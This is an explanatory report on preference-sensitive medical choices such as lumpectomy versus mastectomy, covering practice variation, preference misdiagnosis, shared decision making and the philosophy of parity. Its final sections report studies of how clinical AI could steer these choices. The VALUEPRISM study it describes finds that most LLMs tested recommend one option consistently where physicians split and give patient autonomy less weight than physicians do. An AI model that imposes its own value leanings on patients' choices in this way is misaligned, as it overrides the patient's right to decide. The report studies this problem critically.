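# Clinical AI and Treatment Choices That Depend on Patient Preferences

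## What makes a medical decision preference-sensitive?

A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically reasonable options where the best one depends on how the patient weighs their benefits and harms. Many common treatments involve such a decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in these decisions by predicting how patients will fare, advising doctors and answering patients' questions about treatment. Medical facts narrow the choice, but even a system that has every fact about the disease cannot identify the best option without information about the patient's priorities.

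Surgery for early-stage breast cancer is the standard example. A surgeon can remove the whole breast (mastectomy) or only the tumor and some tissue around it (lumpectomy, also called breast-conserving surgery), usually followed by radiotherapy. Clinical trials found about the same long-term survival with either approach, and guidelines treat the two as equivalent for survival, according to *Measuring decision quality*, a study that tested a questionnaire for breast surgery patients.

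The operations differ in almost every other way. Mastectomy removes the breast, and some women then wear a prosthesis or have reconstructive surgery, with a longer recovery. Lumpectomy keeps most of the breast and usually heals faster, but it involves radiotherapy, sometimes a repeat operation, and a risk that the cancer returns in the same breast and needs more surgery. According to *Preference-sensitive care*, a briefing from the Dartmouth Atlas Project, a long-running American research program that compares medical care across regions, the choice should rest on the woman's own opinion of these outcomes rather than her physician's.

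Molenaar, Oort and colleagues (2004), in *Predictors of patients' choices for breast-conserving therapy or mastectomy*, followed Dutch patients with early breast cancer who were offered both treatments. Of these women, 123 chose breast-conserving therapy and 49 chose mastectomy. Two women with the same tumor and the same information can choose differently without either making a mistake.

Some medical decisions don't depend on the patient's preferences. Surgeons and patients agree that a broken hip needs surgical repair, and guidelines recommend it. Preferences do matter in treating chronic stable angina, which is predictable chest pain from narrowed heart arteries. Drugs spare the patient a procedure but relieve symptoms less well than bypass surgery, and some patients don't live as long on them. Bypass surgery gives lasting relief but carries a real risk of stroke or death.

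Surgery for early prostate cancer removes the cancer but often causes incontinence and impotence, and many of these cancers would never have caused trouble. When the Dartmouth briefing appeared, the evidence on outcomes was also much weaker than for breast cancer. Better trials can strengthen the evidence, but a man would still have to decide how much risk of incontinence to accept for a smaller risk of dying from the cancer, just as breast cancer patients still have to make a personal judgment even though the trials are good.

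### Wennberg's three categories

The term comes from the work of John Wennberg, the physician and epidemiologist whose research led to the Dartmouth Atlas. He sorted medical care into three categories by what should determine how often people receive it.

Effective care is treatment that outcome evidence shows to be necessary, with no serious trade-off for the patient. The Atlas's example was giving beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload, to people who had had a heart attack. Nearly every eligible patient should get effective care, so the typical failure is underuse.

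Preference-sensitive care involves choices, such as lumpectomy or mastectomy, where the patient's values should decide between the trade-offs. Wennberg calls failures in this kind of care "misuse". An operation may be done well and still be the wrong one for that patient.

Supply-sensitive care is care whose frequency depends on the local supply of beds and doctors, and its typical problem is overuse. Wennberg illustrated it by comparing Boston and New Haven, two cities with prestigious teaching hospitals. Bronner and Goodman (2022) recount in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* that Boston's physicians used twice as many resources on their patients as New Haven's did. Most of the extra beds went to medical conditions for which admission is discretionary, and death rates in the two cities were almost identical.

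A health system can aim to provide effective care to close to 100% of eligible patients. For preference-sensitive care, nobody knows the right rate in advance, because it depends on what informed patients choose. Health officials have treated both high lumpectomy rates and low mastectomy rates as marks of good breast surgery, but *Measuring decision quality* explains that neither works because a rate doesn't show whether each woman had the operation that was right for her. In *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, Wennberg (2005) pointed out that effective care accounts for only a small share of medical spending. Most spending by Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, goes to the other two categories.

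### How practice variation exposed the problem

Researchers found this kind of misuse by comparing how often operations were done in different places. Doctors had not noticed it while treating individual patients. Practice variation means differences in treatment rates between places or doctors that patients' illness does not explain. In the earliest well-known case, J. Alison Glover, a British pediatrician, found in the 1930s that tonsillectomy rates differed roughly tenfold between school districts. In one district, Hornsey, a new school health officer took over deciding which children needed the operation. Within a year the rate fell by a factor of ten and stayed low, although the children had not changed.

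Wennberg found the same pattern in Vermont, where he directed a federal program meant to bring medical advances to every region. He expected some towns to be getting too little care. He and the statistician Alan Gittelsohn divided the state into 13 hospital service areas, grouping towns by the hospital their residents used most, and compared admissions, operations, doctors and spending per person. In *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973) reported wide differences between neighboring communities in all of these, and inferred that doctors had considerable uncertainty about how effective many services were.

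The most quoted figures on surgery rates in Vermont reach readers second-hand. *Braveheart*, Mahar's magazine profile of Wennberg, reports that 70% of children in Stowe had lost their tonsils by age 15, against 20% in Waterbury, the next town. The Lown Institute's *New study reveals long-term risks of tonsillectomy* gives 60% for the higher town, so the exact gap is uncertain. *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*, an opinion column in The Kent Stater, reports that a woman's chance of having her uterus removed varied threefold across the state and a man's chance of having his prostate removed varied fourfold. It also reports a more than tenfold difference in tonsillectomy between Morrisville and Middlebury. The column is a weak source for precise figures, but differences of this size fit what other researchers found elsewhere.

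Wennberg and Gittelsohn could not say which Vermont area's rate of care was right. They thought too much care was as likely as too little, and death rates were no lower in the areas that spent more.

Breast surgery varied just as widely. In 1992–93, 48% of Medicare patients with early breast cancer in Elyria, Ohio, had breast-conserving surgery, compared with 23% in nearby Cleveland, under 12% in Columbus, and 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. The Dartmouth Atlas Project found it implausible that differences in what women wanted could explain gaps this large. A reporter found a more direct explanation in Rapid City, where one surgeon did nearly all the breast cancer operations, strongly favored mastectomy, and did not offer patients the alternative.

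Doctors agree on how to treat hip fracture, so its repair rates show how much variation to expect when they agree. Across the 306 US hospital regions, rates of back surgery varied more than seven times as much as rates of hip fracture repair, and rates of hip replacement almost five times as much. The number of local surgeons does not account for this. The Vermont study had found that use of a service rose with the number of doctors providing it, but in 1999 the supply of orthopedic surgeons explained only about 1% of the regional variation in knee replacement. Rates seemed to depend on which operations the local surgeons had chosen to specialize in. The rate of knee replacement in Fort Myers, Florida, was about three times the rate in Manhattan, while the rate in Miami, also in south Florida, was only 30% higher than Manhattan's.

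Such gaps have persisted. A 2015 Australian government report found a 6.5-fold difference in children's tonsillectomy rates between areas, according to *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy*.

### Doctors' beliefs against patients' preferences

If neither illness nor patients' wishes seem able to explain the gaps, the remaining explanation is doctors' opinions. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) surveyed both doctors and patients. They gave US cardiologists and primary care doctors written cases, such as an 85-year-old with severe heart failure who was already on the maximum medication, and asked what they would recommend. They asked Medicare patients whether they would want a test that their doctor considered unnecessary, a respirator that would prolong their life by a week or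 a month, or drugs that would ease their last days but might shorten them. They then compared the answers with Medicare spending in 74 regions.

The study sorted doctors by their answers. "Cowboys", about a quarter of the sample, regularly recommended intensive treatment beyond what clinical guidelines supported. "Comforters", 37%, would usually discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort. A region's shares of cowboys and comforters, together with how often its doctors called patients back for routine visits, explained over 60% of the regional variation in spending in the last two years of life. Patients' stated preferences alone explained 20%, and adding them to the doctors' answers raised the share explained only from about 62% to 66%. Few doctors reported making decisions for financial reasons. Heart attack patients in regions with more cowboys cost more to treat but were no more likely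 to be alive a year later.

This finding calls for caution because the patients were answering hypothetical questions. Cutler and colleagues concede that the survey may have measured patients' preferences less accurately than doctors' beliefs, which would make preferences seem to matter less than they do. Spending near the end of life is also quite different from a choice between two breast operations. An earlier study by Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams followed Medicare enrollees who moved between low- and high-spending regions, and attributed about half of the spending gap to the patients and half to the place. The patients' half includes everything they brought with them, and the method could not isolate their preferences.

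On balance, the evidence supports the view that local doctors' beliefs are a better predictor of how much care people in a region get than local patients' wishes are. Patients within a region may still differ enormously in what they want. If they do, a doctor who treats them all alike will be wrong about many of them.

### Preference misdiagnosis

What goes wrong in a single consultation is the subject of Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, a report for the King's Fund, a British health policy institute. Doctors, they argue, learn to think of treatment as a function of diagnosis:

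T = f(D)

Get the diagnosis right and the treatment follows. For much of modern medicine they think the correct formula has two inputs:

T = f(D<sub>M</sub>, D<sub>P</sub>)

D<sub>M</sub> is the medical diagnosis. D<sub>P</sub> is the preference diagnosis, meaning the doctor's inference of what the patient would choose if fully informed. A preference misdiagnosis is an error in D<sub>P</sub>.

Mulley and colleagues describe Susan, who is 78, has heart failure and learns that she has breast cancer. Her surgeon insists on a mastectomy, and she has one. Afterwards she talks to a friend her age who took hormone therapy to slow her own cancer because she thought something else would probably kill her first. Susan realizes that she would have chosen the same. Another woman, Linda, has breast surgery because of a biopsy mix-up, though she never had cancer. Her hospital investigates at once, but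 nobody investigates Susan's case because her cancer was real, the operation went well and no record shows an error. They call Susan's case a silent misdiagnosis.

Their best-known evidence comes from a survey of breast cancer patients and doctors. Doctors believed that 71% of patients rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, but the actual figure was 59%. Most of the Dutch women who had the choice took a lumpectomy, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that few women want one. A woman may choose the smaller operation because she wants a faster recovery. The survey shows that doctors misjudge patients' reasons, which will sometimes lead them to get the choice wrong too.

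Canadian researchers found a similar gap for knee surgery. They interviewed people in the general population about knee pain, then examined and X-rayed them. Only 14% of the people whom doctors judged suitable for surgery wanted an operation. The suitable people outnumbered those having surgery by more than ten to one, so a doctor who considered only clinical need would have seen massive undertreatment.

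Asking patients what they want is not enough, partly because what they want depends on what they believe. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (*BMJ*, 2012) cites an American study in which nearly 90% of patients having an elective procedure to open a narrowed heart artery thought it would lower their risk of a heart attack, although trials had shown that for their condition it would not. Their preference rested on a false belief. A preference diagnosis is supposed to identify what patients would choose if they knew the facts.

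This relies heavily on the doctor's inference about what the patient would want, which the doctor's own view can easily influence. Mulley and colleagues warn doctors against asking "What would I do in this situation?" and add that no inference is needed when a well-informed patient makes a choice that fits their stated priorities. They recommend decision support for patients, and two of the three had professional ties to organizations that produce it. Those ties are a reason to examine the evidence for decision support closely, though they do not change the survey figures.

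### Shared decision making and decision aids

Shared decision making means that clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's values. The *BMJ* article describes it as three conversations. In "team talk" the clinician explains that there is more than one reasonable option and that the right one depends on what matters to the patient. This step is easy to skip, as happened in Rapid City. In "option talk" the clinician lists the options, including doing nothing for now where that is feasible, goes through the risks and benefits of each, and watches how the patient reacts. Finally, in "decision talk" the patient chooses, or asks for a recommendation and gets one that fits the priorities they have described.

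A patient decision aid is a tool, such as a booklet, video, website or single-page table, that supports these conversations. It states the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which outcomes matter most to them. Researchers have tested decision aids in many trials, and patients who use them are generally better informed.

### Where AI enters

AI can enter a preference-sensitive decision at three points, and each carries its own risk of settling the patient's question for them.

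One use of clinical AI is to predict outcomes from data on past patients, such as a woman's chance of recurrence after lumpectomy or a man's chance of incontinence after prostate surgery. In Mulley and colleagues' formula, these predictions improve the medical input but add nothing to the preference input. A prediction tool is still not automatically neutral, because a developer who has it predict only survival puts survival at the center of the conversation. For early breast cancer, survival is the one outcome that hardly differs between the options.

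The other two points involve large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. A doctor can describe a case to an LLM and ask what to do. If the answer names one operation, it may reinforce the doctor's habit or replace it with the model's default, without anyone consulting the patient. Patients can also ask an LLM themselves, before or after the appointment, with no doctor present. Whatever the LLM emphasizes may then shape what the patient wants before the doctor has asked.

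How many patients use LLMs is uncertain and changing quickly. Moser, Buchecker and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source*, surveyed 400 patients having radiotherapy and 200 health professionals between March 2024 and February 2025. They found that 18.2% of the patients used LLMs, compared with 69.5% of the professionals. Only 16.5% of patients were convinced that LLMs provide all the information they would need for shared decision making in cancer care, and about two thirds expected to keep trusting physicians more even as the technology improved. The survey covered patients in only one specialty, and because it closed almost two years ago, 18.2% is more likely to understate current use than overstate it. At the time, clinicians were more likely than patients to bring an LLM into a treatment decision.

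In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries of their LLM use for four weeks and then interviewed them. The patients used LLMs to understand medical terms, prepare for appointments, get emotional support and negotiate treatment decisions with their clinicians. Because the researchers recruited people specifically to study their LLM use, the study can't show how common these uses are. It does show that LLMs can play a part in treatment decisions by helping patients negotiate.

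A doctor who always leans toward one treatment is an old problem, but it affects only that doctor's patients. The women of Rapid City had a surgeon who favored mastectomy, but they could have traveled to one who favored lumpectomy. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 difficult cases, each with two reasonable recommendations. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. A typical LLM, asked the same question ten times, gave the same answer nearly every time. Chandak and colleagues worry that a single widely used model would "amplify its particular values to patients at scale".

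This problem could be smaller if patients and doctors use many different models, since models differ from one another. A developer who finds a leaning can also correct it for everyone at once, much as the new health officer in Hornsey changed the tonsillectomy rate within a year. But someone has to find the leaning first. Glover and Wennberg found theirs because neighboring towns differed when they should not have. If doctors and patients everywhere took advice from the same model, treatment rates in those towns would become similar, and comparing Stowe with Waterbury would not reveal the leaning.

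## When are two treatments on a par?

A system that leans toward one treatment does the most damage when the other is just as reasonable, so it is important to recognize those cases. Doctors call two treatments "equivalent" or "a toss-up" in three situations: good studies show that the outcomes are nearly equal, each treatment is better in one way and worse in another, or the studies are too weak to compare them. Patients need different information in each situation.

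### Nearly equal, traded off or unknown

Suppose two exercise programs each relieve back pain in 60% of patients. If large trials show that the true difference is at most two percentage points either way, the programs are nearly equal. The doctor can tell the patient to expect much the same result and to choose by cost, convenience or a coin toss.

Suppose instead that the only trial was so small that either program could be 25 points better. The figure is still 60% for both, but nobody knows which program works better. The doctor should say so, give the range, and mention whether waiting is safe or a trial is open. The two cases are easy to confuse because "studies found no difference" is true of both. The problem is common with drugs for rare diseases. *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources* explains that many of these drugs arrive with small, short studies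 that measure stand-ins for the outcomes patients care about.

The breast cancer operations are nearly equal on survival but involve trade-offs on almost everything else, so a surgeon who calls them equivalent is misleading about the rest. A woman choosing between them should hear how large each difference is and which priorities would favor each operation.

Many decisions involve both a trade-off and weak evidence, as the choice of treatment for early prostate cancer did when the Dartmouth briefing appeared. The patient then needs to hear about both.

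### A worked example

These illustrative figures do not describe any real operation.

| | Surgery | Conservative care |
|---|---|---|
| Relief of symptoms | 90% | 60% |
| Lasting harm | 10% | 1% |

Out of every 100 patients, surgery relieves 30 more and leaves 9 more with lasting harm. Let relief be worth 1 and let the harm cost c, so that a patient with c = 3 thinks the harm is three times as bad as relief is good. The expected value of surgery is 0.90 − 0.10c and that of conservative care is 0.60 − 0.01c. Surgery therefore leads by

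0.30 − 0.09c

Surgery's lead disappears at c = 0.30 / 0.09, or about 3.3. Of two patients with the same medical facts, one with c = 2 does better with surgery, by 0.70 to 0.58, while one with c = 4 does better with conservative care, by 0.56 to 0.50.

The facts are usually uncertain too. If the true difference in relief is between 0.15 and 0.45, the flip point is between about 1.7 and 5. Surgery is then better for every patient whose c is below 1.7, and conservative care for every patient whose c is above 5. In between, the better treatment depends on the true difference in relief, which nobody knows yet. A larger trial would narrow that range, but it would not show where a particular patient's c falls.

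A system that displays "surgery: 0.70" has used c = 2, whether or not the patient would agree. The score also doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is.

Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, shows the same problem with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit that multiplies years of life by a score for their quality. One imaginary technology adds 10 years of life and quality gains worth 1.6, for a total of 11.6. Another adds 8 years and quality gains worth 4, for a total of 12. The second technology has the higher total, but a patient who most wants to live longer might well choose the first. Reporting the two gains separately would show this trade-off.

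Herlitz also has a deeper objection, that single scores cannot correctly describe how two treatments compare if neither is better and they are not equally good. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

### Parity and the small-improvement argument

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that there is another way. Her medical case is a condition that a patient can relieve only by accepting either a week of severe pain or a year of medium-grade headache. The question is which hurts less overall. Suppose that the patient thinks hard and judges that neither does. It is tempting to conclude that the two are equally painful, but the small-improvement argument is meant to show that this doesn't follow. With a headache that ends one day early as the improvement, it runs like this:

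1. Neither the week of pain nor the year of headache is better than the other.
2. A headache that lasts a year less a day is better than one that lasts the full year.
3. The shortened headache is still not better than the week of pain.
4. If the original options had been equal, anything better than one would have been better than the other. By step 3 this is false, so they were not equal.

If someone thinks a day is too small to notice, Chang advises making the improvement larger, but still too small to settle the choice.

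Chang concludes that the options are on a par. They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. The difference between them has a size but doesn't favor either one. Options on a par are very different in kind but roughly as good overall, so a large enough change to one of them would make one better than the other. A five-minute headache would clearly be better than a week of severe pain.

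The argument also applies to the worked example, where the formula implies that raising surgery's success rate from 90% to 91% should settle the choice for a patient whose c is exactly 3.3. If she is still torn at 91%, no single value of c describes her accurately. A system that asked her for a number would get one, but it would be more precise than her values are.

Parity also changes how a person can sensibly choose. It is fine to toss a coin between equal options. When options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit to one by putting her will behind something it offers, and so give herself a new reason to choose it. A person can also drift into one of the options without committing, and that is not irrational either.

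### Rival explanations

In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, so it depends on how well she rules out the alternatives.

The simplest alternative to parity is that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the patient doesn't know which. Chang replies that people have authority over some of these judgments. If the question is which option feels more painful to the patient, there is no hidden fact for her to discover. This seems right for Chang's example of desserts, where the chooser can taste both. It is much less convincing in medicine, because a patient who has never had a year of headache may be wrong about how bad it would be. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses choices like this, where people learn what an outcome is worth to them only by living through it. If ignorance is the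 explanation, a system should show what is uncertain and offer accounts from patients who have lived with each outcome, though these are imperfect evidence because they reflect other people's values.

Joseph Raz explains the cases by incommensurability, meaning that no overall comparison holds between the options. Herlitz quotes him as saying that the mark of incommensurability is that neither option is better and some third option is, or could be, better than one but not the other. Raz thinks choosing can still be rational, because simply wanting one of the options is enough to justify taking it. Chang objects that if wanting an option counts, it should have counted in the original comparison.

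Chang uses "incommensurable" more narrowly, for values that share no unit of measurement. The lack of a shared unit doesn't by itself make a choice hard. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* discusses an example from Baron, in which a pregnant woman needs treatment for a dangerous brain infection and the treatment raises her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. She accepts without hesitation. Baron takes this as evidence that people can trade such values off, but the article replies that she could be following a simple rule that needs no shared unit. On Raz's view, a system should report each outcome in its own terms, give no combined score, and accept a patient's liking for one option without asking her to justify it.

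John Broome thinks the hard cases are vague. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares "better than" with "redder than". Some colors are definitely redder than a given orange, some definitely are not, and for others there is no definite answer. He treats a vague term as a set of precise versions, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. In the worked example, each exact value of c that fits what the patient cares about would be one precise version of "better than". Surgery is definitely better for her only if it is better at every such value.

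Vagueness can explain how two choices that each look reasonable can leave a patient worse off, which the other accounts struggle to explain. Suppose a patient turns down an operation with a 10% risk of harm and chooses conservative care. A month later, she accepts the same operation at another hospital, where the risk is 12%. She has ended up with a worse version of an option she could have had. Broome, whose own example is a wartime student choosing between his mother and the Free French, can explain what went wrong, because on every precise version of "better", one of her two choices was a mistake.

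Chang replies in the same collection that people can settle a vague question by decree. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can agree to call him bald, and nothing remains to be decided. But if a doctor decrees that surgery is better, the patient still has to decide whether it is. Chang also denies that a good account should rule out sequences like the one above.

If Broome is right, the natural display is a range, such as "surgery is better if you consider the harm less than about three times as important as the relief". A system could also flag when a new choice conflicts with an earlier one. It shouldn't block the new choice, since Broome accepts that the patient may reasonably regret the earlier one.

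If Chang is right, a system can help a patient think about what she wants to commit to, but it can't commit for her. Villiger argues that a reason written by an LLM can become the patient's own if she recognizes and adopts it, but that simply doing what the model suggests would not count as committing. Villiger also warns that a system can hardly learn about parity from behavior, because someone who commits to an option looks just like someone who always preferred it, and someone who drifts looks indifferent. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag possible parity when the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well.

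Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and a medical system doesn't need to. It is most useful for the system to find out whether more information could resolve the choice. If it could, the system should help the patient get that information or tell her that nobody has it. If not, none of these accounts gives the system grounds for saying which treatment is better without her input.

### Clinical equipoise and conditional recommendations

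The best-known medical concept for an unsettled choice between treatments is clinical equipoise. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman introduced it in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) to explain when doctors may ethically assign patients to treatments in a trial. The usual view was that each investigator had to be personally uncertain which treatment was better. Freedman called this theoretical equipoise, a state in which the evidence for both sides balances exactly, and pointed out that the slightest new finding or hunch destroys it. One breast cancer trial had closed for lack of patients, and its investigators blamed much of the difficulty on doctors who were not in equipoise.

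Clinical equipoise requires only that the expert community disagree. An investigator can strongly prefer one treatment, as long as she recognizes that competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial should then be able to settle the dispute.

Evidence can end equipoise, but two treatments can remain on a par even when all the evidence is in. The breast cancer trials settled the question of survival, and women still had to choose between treatments. When a system accurately reports that "experts disagree," a patient may conclude that she should wait until they agree.

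Schafer, a writer on trial ethics, proposed that a patient's values could restore equipoise even when the investigator favored one treatment. Freedman rejected this because doctors would be offering treatment they judged inferior for that patient. His reply works if the doctor can make that judgment alone. In the worked example she can't, because which treatment is inferior depends on the patient's c.

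Clinical guidelines use a different marker, the strength of a recommendation. Many rate their advice with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Under its core version, panels make a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and a conditional, or weak, one when the balance is less clear (*Core GRADE 7*, 2025). In that article, Guyatt and colleagues tell panels to start with evidence about patients' values and with the minimal important difference, the smallest change in an outcome that patients perceive as important. Panels should also state the values behind each recommendation.

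The conditional label is a useful warning, but panels use it for two of the situations that patients need to tell apart. A panel may use it when good evidence shows a close trade-off, and will use it in nearly all cases where the evidence is of low certainty, even if the estimated benefit is large. To tell a patient whether the choice depends on her values or on missing research, a system also needs the certainty rating and the panel's statement of values. A conditional recommendation still favors one option, so a system that omits the word "conditional" presents a hedged suggestion as plain advice.

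### Rules that use order instead of scores

Two dermatologists, Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, propose changing how a system gets from predictions to advice. One of their two main arguments is about small errors. Let Δ be the true lead of one treatment and σ the typical error in estimating it. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the chance that the estimate favors the wrong treatment is

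Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ gives the share of the curve below a point. In the worked example, treating 0.15 to 0.45 as a 95% range makes σ about 0.077. For a patient with c = 1, surgery's lead is 0.21 and the chance of naming the wrong treatment is about 0.3%. For a patient with c = 3, the lead is only 0.03 and the chance is about 35%. Errors in estimating c would add to this, and Sengupta and Panda note that real clinical errors are often worse than the normal curve suggests.

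They also argue that patients can often rank outcomes without being able to say how much more one matters than another. A patient may know that she cares more about avoiding a stroke than about avoiding a daily pill, but not whether it matters five times as much or fifty. Adding and subtracting scores based on such answers gives a false impression of precision.

Their solution keeps the detailed prediction model but replaces the final scoring step. The system first removes treatments that are unsafe or out of reach. Then it removes any treatment that another one matches or beats under every plausible estimate and set of values, which they call robust dominance. It ignores differences smaller than a tolerance ε, which could be the minimal important difference. If several treatments remain, it asks the patient a short question or shows all the remaining treatments and the preference that separates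 them.

They illustrate this with an imagined patient who has severe psoriasis, a history of alcoholism and little money. The system drops the biologic drugs because he can't afford them, and methotrexate because of the danger to his liver. That leaves three drugs to discuss. Under a weighted score, methotrexate's many small conveniences could have outweighed the danger.

Robust dominance works well on the worked example. If a patient's c lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, surgery is better by at least 0.15 − 0.135 = 0.015, and the system can tell her so. If her c lies between 2 and 4, neither treatment dominates, so the system shows her both.

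Other parts of the proposal work less well. One tie-breaker, minimax regret, picks the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. For a patient with a known c, the worst shortfall is 0.09c − 0.15 for surgery and 0.45 − 0.09c for conservative care. These are equal at c = 3.3, where the ordinary score also flips, so the rule gives no extra protection here. A related rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst case. At c = 3, it picks surgery if the uncertain success rate is conservative care's, and conservative care if it is surgery's. It therefore favors whichever treatment researchers have studied better, whatever the patient wants. Sengupta and Panda treat dominance as the default and would use regret only where the outcome scales are credible.

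The system should also apply its tolerance, ε, to each outcome separately rather than to the total score. One of their sample messages tells the patient that two treatments are "indistinguishable within ε" and that the choice depends on her preferences. If ε applied to the total score, a patient with c = 3.3 would get this message about treatments that differ by 30 cases of relief and 9 of lasting harm per 100 patients.

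Ranking outcomes can also make the patient's choice for her. Sengupta and Panda's psoriasis system compares safety first and convenience later. In the worked example, a system that compared lasting harm first would give everyone conservative care, including the patient with c = 1, who would accept the risk of surgery. Few people would object to ruling out a drug that could destroy the liver, but many would accept a 10% risk for a much better chance of relief. Ordinal rules avoid false precision about how much outcomes matter, but they still require someone to choose the order.

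The proposal has not yet been tested in an experiment. Sengupta and Panda predict that their rules will help most in near-ties, and that showing patients the acceptable options, along with the preference that decides between them, will lower decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how unsure patients feel about a choice. They also warn that "Robustness is a choice, not a free lunch": if designers allow too wide a range of plausible values, the rules eliminate almost no treatments. In the worked example, a system that assumed c could be anywhere from 0 to 10 would show both treatments to every patient, including those whose own priorities clearly favor one.

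## Do current models take sides where doctors disagree?

Most LLMs tested so far take sides, and they usually take the same side each time. It is less clear whether these leanings fall outside the range found among doctors, or how much harm a consistent leaning does.

### Fifty dilemmas put to models and doctors

The most detailed evidence comes from VALUEPRISM, the test that Chandak and colleagues built from their 50 two-option cases. In one case, a doctor must choose between holding a patient in a psychiatric emergency against their will and discharging them. In another, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue. The doctors can continue intensive care or take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable.

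GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the medical ethics literature. Physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts, rejected 60 and edited almost half of those they kept. They often rejected a case because the answer depended on clinical evidence, so the remaining 50 mostly depend on values and would stay hard even with better research.

In January 2026 the researchers gave each of twelve LLMs every case ten times, using a setting that lets answers vary. The instructions told the model to act as an experienced physician advising a patient and to recommend one of the two options. Twenty-five US physicians answered the same cases once each.

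Chandak and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy. If p is the share of answers that choose the first option, entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly between two options. The physicians' median was 0.855, the value for an 18–7 split. Eleven of the twelve models had a median of 0 across repeated answers. The models were about as consistent on the cases that most divided physicians as on the others, so a patient can't tell from a model's consistency whether doctors agree.

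To check whether the models picked a side only because the instructions demanded it, the researchers dropped that demand and retested ten of the models. About 99% of the replies still recommended one option, and the median entropy was still 0. However, the new prompt still listed the two options and cast the model as a physician, so the check doesn't show what a model does when a patient simply describes her situation.

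The answers also depended little on wording. When the researchers rephrased the value-laden sentences for three models, fewer than 9% of the answers changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the identical text. Reversing the meaning of those sentences, for instance by switching which treatment the patient prefers, changed 23%. The models were clearly responding to the patient's situation, but more than three quarters of their answers stayed the same after the reversal.

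The contrast between 0.855 and 0 counts against the models less than it seems to, because 0.855 measures disagreement among 25 physicians and 0 measures whether one model changes its answer. Nobody asked a physician about the same case ten times, and a physician might be just as consistent. It would be better to compare each model's priorities with each physician's.

### Working back from choices to priorities

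Chandak and colleagues estimated those priorities from the choices themselves. They used four principles common in medical ethics. Autonomy means letting patients decide for themselves, beneficence means doing what is good for them, nonmaleficence means not causing harm that a doctor could foresee, and justice means treating people fairly. For each case, each option scores +1 on a principle it promotes, −1 on one it violates and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two options' scores on principle v in case i is Δ<sub>i,v</sub>. The method then finds the four weights w that best reproduce an adviser's choices across all 50 cases:

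ln(p<sub>i</sub> / (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)) = w<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>i,A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>i,B</sub> + w<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>i,N</sub> + w<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>i,J</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the chance that the adviser picks the first option. A last step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

π<sub>v</sub> = exp(w<sub>v</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>u</sub> exp(w<sub>u</sub>/T)

The constant T is 0.262, the value that best recovered the priorities of simulated decision makers whose true priorities the researchers already knew.

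In the psychiatric case, holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that discharge scores the opposite on all four. Then Δ is +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice, so the right-hand side becomes

2(w<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>N</sub> − w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>J</sub>)

The formula gives a 46% chance of recommending the hold with weights fitted to the whole panel of physicians, and a 76% chance with GPT-5.2's weights. The facts of the case are the same, so the whole gap comes from the weights. Because GPT-5.2 usually gives the same answer when it sees the same case again, the 76% is best read as meaning that it would choose the hold in about three of every four dilemmas like this one.

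The table gives the shares, in percent, for the panel and seven of the twelve models.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8 | 16.1 | 32.0 | 39.1 |
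| Grok 4 | 8.1 | 43.1 | 8.5 | 40.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

The last four models were further from the panel's overall profile than 95% of individual physicians were, and all four gave autonomy far less weight than the panel did. The other eight had overall profiles within the physicians' range. But all twelve models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled panel did, and six gave it a smaller share than any individual physician did. The lowest share among physicians was 16.7%.

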